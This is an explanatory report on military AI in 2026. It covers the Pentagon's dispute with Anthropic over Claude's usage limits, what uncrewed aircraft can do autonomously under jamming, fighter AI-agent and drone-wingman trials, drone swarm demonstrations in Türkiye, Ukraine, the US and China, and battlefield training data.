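In 2026 the United States had a serious dispute with a domestic supplier, Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, including through Maven, a data-analysis system made by the software company Palantir. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

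The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two separate laws.

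The Pentagon's main argument was that a private company should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials phone the company for permission when they needed an exception to its limits. The Pentagon also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for commanders when it reserves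 control over lawful uses.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation that an Anthropic executive had asked about. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

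The evidence in court did not support the fear that Anthropic could switch off its models remotely. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or its contractor had installed it. Its limits on use existed only in the contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation, along with the wider bans, as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked.

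A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly, and the majority read it as requiring no bad motive. The majority also noted that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deception and sabotage rather than a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

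The majority was right that a buyer depends on its supplier for future versions of a model, but this is true of every company that trains models, including the ones that replaced Anthropic. Having several suppliers protects against that risk better than banning one of them. Michael came close to this view when he called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

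Replacing Claude took about seven months. In early March the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days, a deadline that fell at the start of September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved, with Maven having switched months earlier. According to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), the BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Sankar has a commercial interest in saying so, and no public test compares Maven before and after the switch. The Pentagon changed its base model but continued to depend on Palantir as its integrator.

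On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law stands for now.

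Buying from an American company did not prevent this dispute, but it gave the Pentagon more leverage and more alternatives than a foreign customer would have had. Hegseth could threaten to compel Anthropic under American law, and Michael could turn to OpenAI and xAI, which are also American. A British or Turkish minister in the same dispute could not make that threat, and would have to choose a replacement from other American firms, weaker domestic models or open-weight models from China.

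## What can uncrewed aircraft do without a human operator?

In 2026 software can fly an aircraft, keep it roughly on course and follow a vehicle that a person has selected. It is much less reliable at identifying objects, and American fighter pilots have only just begun directing the newest combat drones in flight. Armed forces want these abilities partly because pilots are scarce, but mainly because of jamming.

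### Why jamming pushes states towards autonomy

Most drones rely on signals from navigation satellites and on a radio link that carries commands to the aircraft and video back to the operator. A jammer is a transmitter that drowns out these signals with noise. The defender has an advantage because its jammer can be closer to the aircraft than the operator is, and a radio signal weakens with the square of distance. If the operator is 10 km from the aircraft and an equally powerful jammer is 1 km from it, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger.

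An aircraft that loses its link to the operator must return, wait or continue alone. Returning is usually safest, but it lets an enemy keep the aircraft away with a cheap transmitter, and the aircraft must find its way home without satellite navigation if the enemy has jammed that too. Waiting means circling until the link recovers, which burns fuel and gives gunners a predictable target. To continue, the aircraft needs software that can do everything the operator was doing.

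Nobody can call an uncrewed aircraft back while its communications link is down, however good its software is. This may be tolerable if the aircraft carries only a camera, but it is far more serious if the aircraft is armed.

Uncrewed aircraft can also resist jamming without autonomy. Radios can hop between frequencies, and a second aircraft can relay the signal. Russia and Ukraine both fly small drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot affect, though the fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees. Autonomous software is often more practical for long flights far behind the front.

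### From stable flight to a new route

| Function | What the software receives | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stable flight | Readings of motion, air pressure and airspeed, many times a second | How to set the motors and control surfaces |
| Navigation without satellites | Motion readings and pictures of the ground | Where the aircraft probably is |
| Recognising objects | Video or other images | Whether part of the image shows, say, a lorry, and with what confidence |
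| Following a chosen object | Video, and an object that a person has marked | Where the object is in each new frame |
| Replanning a route | Position, fuel, weather and areas to avoid | Which way to go now |
| Working beside a crewed aircraft | A pilot's orders, both aircraft's positions and sensor data | How to carry out the order safely |

Stable flight is the most mature of these. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic autopilot in 1914, and in 2013 the US Navy's experimental X-47B landed itself on an aircraft carrier. Flight-control software consists mostly of equations that engineers wrote by hand, so they can analyse in advance how it will respond. Ice, battle damage and gusts near the ground still cause trouble because they make the aircraft behave differently from what the equations assume. Manufacturers now treat stable flight as a starting point. Anduril emphasised that its YFQ-44A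 combat drone was semi-autonomous on its first flight (Losey, 2025, *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*).

Navigation without satellites is harder. The software starts from the last known position and adds the aircraft's movements since then. The aircraft's sensors measure acceleration, which the software converts into speed and then into distance, so a small error grows quickly. Over short periods, a constant error *a* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½*at*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.001 metres per second squared, roughly a ten-thousandth of gravity, therefore puts the estimate 45 metres off after five minutes and 180 metres after ten.

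To correct this drift, the software needs to compare its position estimate with something outside the aircraft. Cruise missiles have matched the height of the ground against stored maps since the Cold War, and some newer military drones match camera pictures against satellite images. Image matching works well over towns and road junctions but badly over open sea, fresh snow or unbroken forest. Shelling may also soon change a village so much that it no longer matches its satellite image.

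Recognising objects is the least dependable function, partly because the objects an air force looks for are rare. Suppose the software examines 1,000 patches of ground, 10 of which contain a lorry. If it finds 90% of the lorries and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other patches, it produces 9 correct detections and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its detections are correct. Engineers can make the software stricter, but then it misses more lorries. An analyst can discard 50 false alarms in a few minutes, but no one can check the detections of an aircraft without a communications link while it is flying.

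In practice, an object may also appear only a few pixels wide, be covered by netting, or be an inflatable decoy. Even a correct label such as "lorry" leaves out much of what matters, because a lorry full of shells can look identical from above to one full of refugees.

Firms mostly offer recognition as an aid to human operators. Shephard's *Advances in AI sensing technology reshape how UAV operators interpret battlefield data* says the American firm Sightline Intelligence and the Australian firm Arkeus are developing smaller systems to help operators identify threats. Jonathan Atwood, a former US Army officer who is now a chief executive, told Shephard that the data has to be simpler for operators, to "reduce the cognitive burden". The aim is sensible, but this is a vendor's view and comes without error rates.

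Following an object is easier than identifying one, because a person has already decided what it is. In each new video frame, the software only has to search near the object's expected position for the closest match to the marked object. Consumer drones have followed cyclists this way for about a decade. Tracking fails when the object disappears under trees or when two similar vehicles cross, and the software may then follow the wrong one.

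Replanning a route is routine as long as the map is right. Car navigation works in a similar way, giving each stretch of road a penalty and searching for the route with the lowest total. For an aircraft, the penalties cover fuel, time and danger, and people have to set them. If they rate the danger from a radar too low, the program will send the aircraft past it to save fuel, and if they rate it too high, the aircraft may return without its pictures. An aircraft whose communications are jammed also doesn't receive updates about a recently moved air-defence battery or an airliner crossing its path. Software that replans against an opponent who reacts is still at the trial stage.

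### A reconnaissance flight under jamming

Suppose an unarmed aircraft sets out to photograph railway wagons in a yard 60 km away. Halfway there, jamming cuts its link to the operator and its satellite navigation, but it is programmed to continue. The software has to keep the aircraft stable, estimate its position from features on the ground, choose a route around fog, and recognise the wagons so that the camera can take close-ups.

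If each of these four functions succeeds on 95% of flights and their failures are independent, all four succeed on only about 81% of flights (0.95⁴). For all four to succeed on 95% of flights, each would have to succeed on about 98.7%.

If the link works and an operator can correct four out of five failures, each function effectively fails on only 1% of flights, and about 96% of flights succeed. A manufacturer that tests only with the link working could therefore report a 96% success rate for an aircraft that succeeds on only 81% of flights under jamming.

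Failures are rarely independent. Fog can disrupt both navigation and recognition, so failures tend to occur on the same flights. Everything therefore works on a larger share of flights than it would if failures were independent, though on 95% at most. But if a commander sends out ten aircraft on the same morning, fog may cause most of them to fail.

### Assisted guidance in Ukraine

Ukrainian military pilots choose a target through the drone's camera, and software then follows the target and steers the drone over the last stretch, where the link to the pilot is most likely to fail. The drone is autonomous in only one function, and for a short time. Once the link is lost, the pilot may be unable to reverse the choice of target.

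The available figures are battlefield estimates from early 2025. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated that 60–80% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS put the success rate at 10–20% under manual control and 70–80% with autonomous guidance. At the midpoints of Bondar's ranges, a unit would use nearly seven drones per hit under manual control and between one and two with autonomous guidance.

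These figures are uncertain. The RUSI estimate implies that 20–40% of drones reached their targets, about twice Bondar's figure for manual control, though the two may measure different things. Units also didn't assign drones to crews at random, and may give the best equipment to their best pilots or keep it for clear days and large vehicles. Developers also benefit from a high figure. A substantial improvement is still very plausible, because the software takes over when manual control tends to fail. A fivefold improvement along the whole front is much less certain, and both sides have since changed their drones and jammers.

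### Saab's AI agents

Air combat is a hard test of replanning because the opponent tries to defeat every plan. In 2023 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, flew AI agents (programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal) in a modified F-16 against a crewed one, with safety pilots aboard. In 2025 Sweden's Saab flew its Gripen E fighter three times using Centaur, an agent from the German start-up Helsing.

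The Swedish state's procurement agency, FMV, funded the trial, and a safety pilot was ready to take over, according to Nordic Defence Sector. The scenarios were beyond visual range, where opponents track each other by sensor and would fire missiles from long range. The jet handed control to the AI agent, Centaur, which flew the manoeuvres and cued the pilot to fire, Breaking Defense reported. On the third flight, on 3 June, the opponent was a real Gripen D. The team varied the starting distances and speeds, and switched off data from the command system to see whether the agent could cope without it, according to Saab (2025).

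Centaur was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score and gradually favours the actions that score well. Helsing claims more than 500,000 flight hours of this training, according to GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*. A pilot flying 200 hours a year would need 2,500 years to match that. According to a presentation by Nilsson (2025), Saab's head of advanced programs, the project's main goal was to develop an agent and fly it in an ordinary production aircraft within six months.

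The trial is good evidence that an agent can move from a simulator into a real fighter, but much weaker evidence of how well the agent fights. Saab announced a success without saying how many engagements the agent won or lost. Its innovation chief said only that it was not a given whether the pilot or the AI would win, Gandhi reports in *AI takes over Gripen E fighter jet in dogfight trial*. Three flights are also too few to establish a failure rate, since an agent that failed on 63% of its flights would still complete three in a row without failure about one time in twenty.

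Saab has since revealed that it has agents of its own. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reported in November that the company had tested them aboard a Gripen E for around two years, on tasks such as assessing an area and judging the damage after a strike. The Gripen keeps its mission software separate from its flight-control software, so Saab should be able to change an agent quickly without altering the flight controls.

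Nilsson told journalists that the agents were ready for operational deployment and that the only constraint was how fast FMV and the air force could absorb them. This could take "months, or single digits of years", a range from early 2027 to 2035. Shephard's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reported the optimistic end, with operational testing or use within months. The claim of readiness comes from the maker, and an air force may reasonably take years to decide whether it trusts such software.

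Saab also has much more computing power for training. Sferical AI, a centre in Linköping that it owns with other Swedish-based companies, has 1,152 advanced Nvidia chips. According to Saab's figures in AIN, it can simulate a one-hour test flight a billion times in the time older computers took to do so 1,200 times. The extra training helps only as far as the simulator is realistic. If it misrepresents an enemy's radar, the agent will learn to fight an opponent that differs from the real one, however many flights it practises.

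On all these flights, the fighter carried a pilot who could deal with an emergency the agent had never encountered. Saab has not yet built its own uncrewed combat aircraft. In August 2026 it displayed a full-scale model of the A3-001, a concept for high-risk missions alongside crewed aircraft (Saab, 2026). The company intends to fly uncrewed demonstrators before 2030, and Nilsson, quoted in Janes, describes the A3 as a concept for the mid-2030s.

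### American drones beside crewed fighters

A drone that accompanies a fighter has to turn a short order into a long series of actions. If the pilot sends it to patrol an area, its software must choose a height, speed and pattern of turns, monitor its fuel, stay clear of other aircraft and send back its sensor data. The pilot is flying a jet, often alone in the cockpit, so a drone that needs constant correction may be worse than having no drone. The software may also carry out an order in a way the pilot did not intend.

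The US Air Force is buying two types of collaborative combat aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. It practised first with an older drone, the MQ-20. An F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 over Nevada on 21 October 2025, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025), which drew on a General Atomics press release. Army Recognition describes a later test at Edwards Air Force Base in California, in which the drone's software turned orders from an F-22 into manoeuvres, waypoints, a patrol and a practice engagement with an airborne threat.

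The new aircraft went through similar steps in 2026. Military Times (2026) reported in February that the YFQ-42A had carried out commands for more than four hours on its first semi-autonomous mission, with the operator on the ground. The U.S. Air Force said a tactics-development unit led an exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards in April. Both types flew alongside crewed fighters over the summer, but the fighter pilots did not control them. In September, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) still described actual teaming trials as "on the horizon".

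In the first such trial, in early October, an F-22 pilot gave high-level orders to a YFQ-44A, and the drone's software carried them out through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The trial tested the programme's central idea, that a busy pilot can delegate. However, it involved only one drone, and the announcement did not include how often the pilot had to repeat or correct an order.

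Both types have also fired missiles, the YFQ-44A in July and the YFQ-42A in November. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reported that both shot at digital targets over the Mojave Desert. The tests show that the aircraft can carry and launch a missile, but they are poor evidence of whether the aircraft can recognise a target, since there was no real aircraft to identify among other objects in the sky.

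The Air Force awarded production contracts in June, about four months before a fighter pilot directed either type in flight. It wants more than 150 of the aircraft by the end of the decade. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $996.5 million for the programme and another $150 million for advance procurement.

The Air Force buys the software that carries out missions separately from the aircraft, which makes this order less reckless than it looks. *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026) explains that the aim is to update the software easily while keeping the same aircraft. Six other companies will compete to develop the software, according to *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026). This arrangement should make it easier to replace poor software, but it also means that two YFQ-44As that look identical could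 have quite different abilities.

Both types are due to take part in Emerald Flag, an exercise in December 2026 that should provide the next evidence. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would "provide limited details" afterwards, and would not discuss its goals in advance.

### Türkiye's Kızılelma

Türkiye is ahead of the United States in putting a jet of this kind into service. Baykar delivered the first three Kızılelma aircraft to the security forces in November 2026, after acceptance tests, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Türkiye’nin ilk insansız savaş uçağı KIZILELMA envantere girdi*. Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s unmanned Kizilelma fighter jet enters military service* (2026) linked the delivery to Ankara's efforts to maintain its air deterrent. The aircraft first flew in December 2022, just under four years before delivery.

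The manufacturer Baykar says Türkiye is the first country to bring an uncrewed combat aircraft into service. The claim depends on a narrow definition of that term, because air forces have flown armed drones for more than two decades. In 2025, China's air force also released video of its GJ-11, a jet-powered strike drone, flying with crewed fighters.

The most impressive trial result comes from a weapons test. *Turkey’s Kızılelma combat drone hits test target in all-Turkish setup* (Yaylali, 2025) reports that on 29 November 2025 the Kızılelma hit an aerial target beyond visual range for the first time, using only Turkish equipment. Because the target was physical, the trial tested the radar and missile more fully than the American shots at digital targets did. But the hit doesn't show how much of the work the software did.

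The Kızılelma has also flown with crewed aircraft. At the Farnborough air show in July 2026, Baykar and the Italian firm Leonardo described a series of autonomous formation flights with Leonardo's M-346 jets, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Baykar ve Leonardo, insanlı ve insansız savaş uçaklarının uçuş testlerinin perde arkasını*. Formation flying requires precise control and reliable collision avoidance, but little judgement about an enemy. In the F-22 trial, the drone had to turn a pilot's orders into combat tasks, so the companies' account is evidence of a narrower skill.

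Baykar says its aircraft has flown 600 test and training sorties so far. This figure, also the manufacturer's own claim, is useful for judging whether the airframe and engine are sound. To judge the aircraft's autonomy, a buyer would need to know how many of those flights continued without a link and how often an operator stepped in.

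## What is a drone swarm, and what has been demonstrated?

Companies and journalists often use the word "swarm" for groups of drones that do not coordinate with one another, such as those in a light show or a mass attack flown by a hundred pilots. Most announcements emphasise the number of aircraft, which is a poor guide to how well they coordinate.

### Four kinds of group

Some large drone attacks use a separate pilot for each drone. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones smuggled close to their targets in lorries, and President Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot. Because people coordinated the drones, an attack twice the size would have needed twice as many pilots.

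A drone light show is a preprogrammed formation. In a 2024 show over Shenzhen, more than 10,000 drones each followed a stored path and timetable. They kept clear of each other because the designers had planned all the paths together. Such a formation cannot adapt if something changes. At a Christmas show in Orlando in 2024, drones collided and fell, injuring a seven-year-old boy. Investigators found errors in how the crew had aligned the show and loaded its flight paths.

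In a centrally run group, one computer on the ground or in a lead aircraft collects position and sensor data from every aircraft and sends each one its next task, so the group can respond to events. A distributed group has no such computer, and each aircraft runs the same rules, exchanges messages with others nearby and works out its own task. Many engineers reserve the word "swarm" for distributed groups.

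Spectators on the ground can rarely tell central from distributed coordination, because a formation such as a ring of drones looks the same under either method. At a Turkish army competition in October 2026, the firm DASAL flew five drones in a ring around a team commander to film in every direction. Three more laid smoke and dived at a target, using "central or distributed" coordination, according to Bulut Kartal's *Dronlar muharebe sahasında yeni yetenekler kazanıyor* (2026).

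Some programmes use "swarm" in their names for a capability they still aim to develop. Jennings (2026) reported in *Baykar, Leonardo demonstrate CUC-T under K-Swarm programme* that Baykar and Leonardo's K-Swarm programme completed its first phase in May 2026 with one crewed M-346 jet controlling one uncrewed Kızılelma.

### Dividing the work by bidding

Distributed groups need a way to divide tasks without a central computer, and one common method is an auction. If three unarmed aircraft have to search three areas for a missing boat, for example, each one calculates how long it would take to reach each area and sends these times to the others as bids.

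| | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Aircraft B | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Aircraft C | 10 | 7 | 8 |

The simplest rule is that the lowest bid wins. A wins North with a bid of 4 minutes. C then wins Middle with 7 minutes, the lowest remaining bid, which leaves B with a 12-minute flight to South. The three flights total 23 minutes.

A better rule is to compare how many minutes each aircraft's flight would gain if it went to its second-closest area instead of its closest. Missing out on North would add 2 minutes to A's flight and 4 to B's, so B gets North. Middle is then the closest remaining area for both A and C. Going to South instead would add 5 minutes for A and only 1 for C, so A gets Middle and C goes to South. The flights now take 5, 6 and 8 minutes, 19 in all, and the last aircraft arrives after 8 minutes instead of 12.

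Every aircraft has the same bids and applies the same rule, so all three separately reach the same answer. A central computer with the same table would try all six possible assignments and pick the best. For larger groups, auctions usually give a good division of the work, though not always the best one.

### What each method loses when links fail

A centrally run group depends on one computer and its links. If a jammer cuts off one aircraft, that aircraft gets no new tasks, but the computer detects that it is missing and can send another in its place. If the computer itself fails, or a jammer cuts off its transmitter, no aircraft gets new tasks. The aircraft must then follow stored instructions, such as flying home.

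A distributed group keeps working after losing any one member, but its members may stop agreeing. Suppose C loses contact with A and B during the search for the boat. Without C's bids, B still takes North and A still takes Middle. C, bidding alone, picks its own nearest area, which is also Middle. A and C now search the same area and no aircraft goes to South, although all three are working and following the rule.

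Designers can reduce this problem by having the aircraft repeat the auction whenever they regain contact, or by giving each one a default area. Many systems mix the two methods, with a central computer setting the plan and the aircraft adjusting it among themselves when they lose contact with that computer. Distributed coordination makes most sense where jamming is likely. For a survey over friendly territory, central control is simpler, and its decisions are easier to reconstruct afterwards.

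### Why large groups are harder

A group of *n* aircraft has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 aircraft form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950. The aircraft share a limited range of radio frequencies. If every aircraft tried to communicate with all the others, messages would collide or be delayed, and the transmissions would also make the group easier to find.

The usual solution is for each aircraft to exchange messages only with its neighbours. If 100 aircraft fly in a ten-by-ten grid, each linked to those directly in front, behind and on either side, they need only 180 links, but a message from one corner to the opposite one has to pass through 18 of them. If each step takes a tenth of a second, the message takes 1.8 seconds to arrive. An aircraft flying at 20 metres per second has moved 36 metres by then, so distant aircraft always receive an outdated position for it.

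Splitting the group also helps, because two groups of ten contain 90 pairs in total, compared with 190 in a single group of 20. But each half then has less information about what the other is doing.

### Türkiye's demonstrations

Turkish firms have demonstrated drone swarms repeatedly in 2026. Most of the aircraft were loitering munitions, small drones that fly to an area, wait, and then dive onto a target and explode. Nearly everything known about these demonstrations comes from the manufacturers.

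The defence company STM flew 20 of its KARGU munitions at a range near Ankara in January. They split into groups and attacked three targets together "upon a single operator command", according to STM's *Swarm UAVs Score Direct Hits in Live Ammunition Test* (2026). On 20 May, STM repeated the attack with 20 aircraft and one operator at EFES-2026, an international exercise on the Aegean coast. STM (2026) called it the first live-ammunition swarm attack in a military exercise. In October, 20 aircraft flew in two groups of ten at the Ateş Serbest exercise, according to a company statement reported in Bulut Kartal's *STM’nin sürü İHA'ları Ateş Serbest-2026'ya damga vurdu* (2026).

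Three successful demonstrations with 20 aircraft are good evidence that the group can fly together, split up and arrive on time. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform in combat, because the exercises took place in front of ministers and generals on ranges the organisers had prepared. Lionel (2026), in *Fire, Steel and Code*, called EFES-2026 "less a military drill and more a national capability demonstration". STM lists resistance to jamming among the system's features, but it doesn't mention a jammer in any of its accounts of these events.

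The operator's role is also unclear. In STM's January account, a person orders the attack. In May its general manager spoke of "fully autonomous destruction of targets", though according to the same announcement the aircraft took off under one operator's control. The company may have changed the procedure, or only the wording, between the two events.

HAVELSAN, a Turkish defence software company, has reported the most informative test. In January it flew a distributed group of its POYRAZ quadcopters and simulated disrupted communications during the mission. Faulty aircraft left the group on their own and the rest continued, according to ASDNews' *HAVELSAN Showcases Autonomous Swarm Drone Capabilities Under Its "Digital Troops" Concept* (2026). One operator could assign the mission from one control station, and the aircraft then approached and attacked without further intervention if preset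 rules and safety conditions were met. HAVELSAN did not publish the number of aircraft. Simulated link losses are also less severe than real jamming, which can cut off many aircraft at once and drown out satellite navigation signals.

Baykar has done similar work with larger aircraft. In a field test shown in April, five of its K2 drones flew in formation and were joined by ten smaller Sivrisinek munitions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s Baykar unveils next-generation homegrown drones* (2026). In October, 20 Sivrisinek flew as a swarm and ten of them broke away to hit targets, according to BlackSeaNews' *Автономний політ у складі рою* (2026), which cites a post by Baykar's chief executive. That report lists the ability to operate under heavy jamming as a feature of the aircraft but does not present it as something tested in the flight.

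In September 2025, Turkish and Arabic media reported that Türkiye had finished developing and testing a system able to coordinate hundreds of drones. OECD's *Turkey Deploys AI-Enabled Autonomous Drone Swarm System*, an AI-written summary of that coverage, does not include the number of drones that flew. Software may well be able to coordinate hundreds of simulated aircraft, but the largest 2026 demonstration with a published count used 20 drones.

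### Toraman and ALFA

The Turkish state's own programme aims to combine more kinds of vehicle. SSB's *Joint Swarm Capability Acquisition (Toraman) Project* describes a swarm of air, land and sea vehicles that a single ground control station will monitor and help to coordinate. SSB gives no numbers or dates. TurDef's *HAVELSAN's Various Digital Troops Perform Joint Operation* reports a similar, earlier test by HAVELSAN, in which two small aircraft, two ground vehicles and five drones divided tasks according to their abilities.

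Groups of mixed vehicles are harder to coordinate than groups of identical ones. A boat cannot take over a drone's task inland, and a ground vehicle may need an hour to travel a distance that an aircraft covers in two minutes. Bids in an auction must account for these limits, or the lowest bid may come from a vehicle that can't do the job.

SSB also organised ALFA-2026, the country's first exercise for AI, quantum technology and autonomous systems. SSB's *ALFA-2026 Yapay Zekâ, Kuantum ve Otonom Sistemler Tatbikatı Bilgi İstek Dokümanı* (2026) scheduled the exercise for 5–9 October and invited firms to take part at their own expense. Haberler's *Savunma Sanayii Başkanı Görgün, ALFA 2026'da konuştu* (2026) reports that SSB's head, Haluk Görgün, spoke at the exercise on 8 October.

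One planned scenario was for swarms of air, land or sea vehicles. SSB set no minimum number of vehicles and no jamming test for this scenario, and let the other details depend on what firms offered. This is a sensible way to find out what products exist, but it makes them hard to compare because each firm can choose a task that suits its own.

In another scenario, drones would share encryption keys over laser links using quantum key distribution, a technique that can reveal eavesdropping. SSB's document describes the network as unbreakable. Better keys protect the content of messages, but jamming can still block them. The most useful scenario may be the simplest, in which a single control station runs different firms' vehicles through a common NATO standard. Otherwise, an army that buys three swarms could need three separate control systems.

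### Ukraine, the United States and China

Ukraine has used small swarms in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that one unit had used software from the Ukrainian firm Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones and never with more than eight. People chose the target area, and the drones coordinated when each would release its bombs. A crew of three ran the operation, which would otherwise have taken nine people. Swarmer had tested up to 25 drones together. The combat swarms were far smaller than those in the exercises, but they are better evidence that swarms are useful because they flew against an enemy that jams radio links every day.

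In 2016, three US Navy fighters released 103 tiny Perdix drones over California, which then got into formation without a preset plan for each aircraft. In 2021, at the end of the US research agency DARPA's OFFSET programme, one person directed 130 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones in a mock town. Current work focuses on cheaper weapons and simpler commands. In January 2026, the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's plain-language instructions into actions by a group of drones. C4 Defence describes an effort to let one operator command a swarm of LUCAS attack drones using Hivemind, software from the American firm Shield AI.

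China claims the largest group of military drones controlled by one person. In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV reported that a single soldier had controlled more than 200 drones in tests involving the National University of Defense Technology. CCTV also said the drones could keep operating under electronic interference. Outsiders cannot check either claim, but the number is plausible because a Chinese state company flew 119 drones together in 2017.

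| Event | Aircraft | Operator's role | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAVELSAN, January 2026 | Not published | One person assigns the mission | Simulated link losses |
| STM near Ankara, January 2026 | 20 | One person orders the attack | None reported |
| STM at EFES-2026, May | 20 | One person; part in the attack unclear | None reported |
| STM at Ateş Serbest, October 2026 | 20 | One person; part in the attack unclear | None reported |
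| Baykar, October 2026 | 20, of which 10 attacked | Not stated | None reported |
| Ukraine, to September 2025 | Usually 3, at most 8 | Crew of three; people choose the area | Real, but no failure rates |
| DARPA, 2021 | 130 real vehicles, 30 simulated | One person gives orders to groups | Not among the reported results |
| China, January 2026 | More than 200 | One soldier | Resistance claimed |

### How many aircraft can one person supervise?

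Researchers who study how people work with robots use a simple estimate that one person can manage about *N*/*I* + 1 aircraft, where *N* is how long each aircraft can operate without attention and *I* is how long it then needs attention. With five minutes of independence and 30 seconds of attention, one person can manage 11 aircraft. If bad weather or jamming cuts the independence to one minute, the number drops to three. A person who managed 11 aircraft comfortably in a trial could therefore lose control of most of them in a real operation.

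Swarms avoid this limit by letting the person give orders to the group as a whole. An order to search a valley takes the same effort for 20 aircraft as for five. In DARPA's 2021 trial, researchers led by Julie Adams of Oregon State University used body sensors to estimate the commander's workload and found that the commander was overloaded only about 3% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the commander was choosing from prepared tactics in an exercise, and other staff looked after the vehicles and safety.

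Addressing the group doesn't help with decisions that have to be made one at a time. Suppose 20 aircraft each report a different object, and a person needs 30 seconds to examine each picture. The last report waits almost ten minutes, about a third of the half-hour or so that a KARGU can stay in the air. The operator can hurry, approve several at once or leave the choice to the software. All three reduce what the person actually checks, even if the label "one operator" stays the same. (Who answers for the resulting attack is a question for the later discussion of human control.)

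### Unplanned behaviour

Aircraft that each follow sensible rules can still get in each other's way. Two drones with identical collision-avoidance rules can both swerve to the same side and then both swerve back, like two people meeting in a corridor. In a dense group, each swerve may force a neighbour to swerve too. Designers can resolve the conflict between two drones by giving one priority, as long as both use the same priority order.

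Sharing information can also spread mistakes. If one aircraft in a group of 20 misidentifies a tractor as a military vehicle and transmits that to the rest, the other 19 may turn towards it. An operator who sees all 20 converging could easily mistake one detection for 20 independent confirmations. A well-designed group would record which aircraft detected the object first and send another to view it from a different angle before the rest respond.

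Testing cannot cover every state a swarm could be in. If each of 20 aircraft may be working, faulty or out of contact, the group has about 3.5 billion possible states (3²⁰), even without counting weather or an opponent's actions. Many of those states are practically equivalent, and engineers can run millions of simulations to look for the dangerous ones. But simulations include only the faults that engineers thought of, so flight trials also need deliberate failures, in groups as large as the buyer intends to use. A successful trial with 20 aircraft would not show how 200 would behave, because delays and the number of possible interactions grow with the size of the group.

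## What is shared training data for, and who gets it?

To learn to recognise vehicles from the air, software needs thousands of labelled pictures of them, preferably taken in war. Few firms can collect these themselves. In 2026 Ukraine opened its archive of battlefield footage, first to its own firms and then to British ones. The firms can train models on it but cannot take it away.

### Why firms lack military data

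Companies can buy data for most civilian purposes, as Reuters' *Ukraine's Vast Battlefield Data a Card in Game for War Support* (2025) pointed out, but armed forces keep most of their data secret because footage can reveal how they operate.

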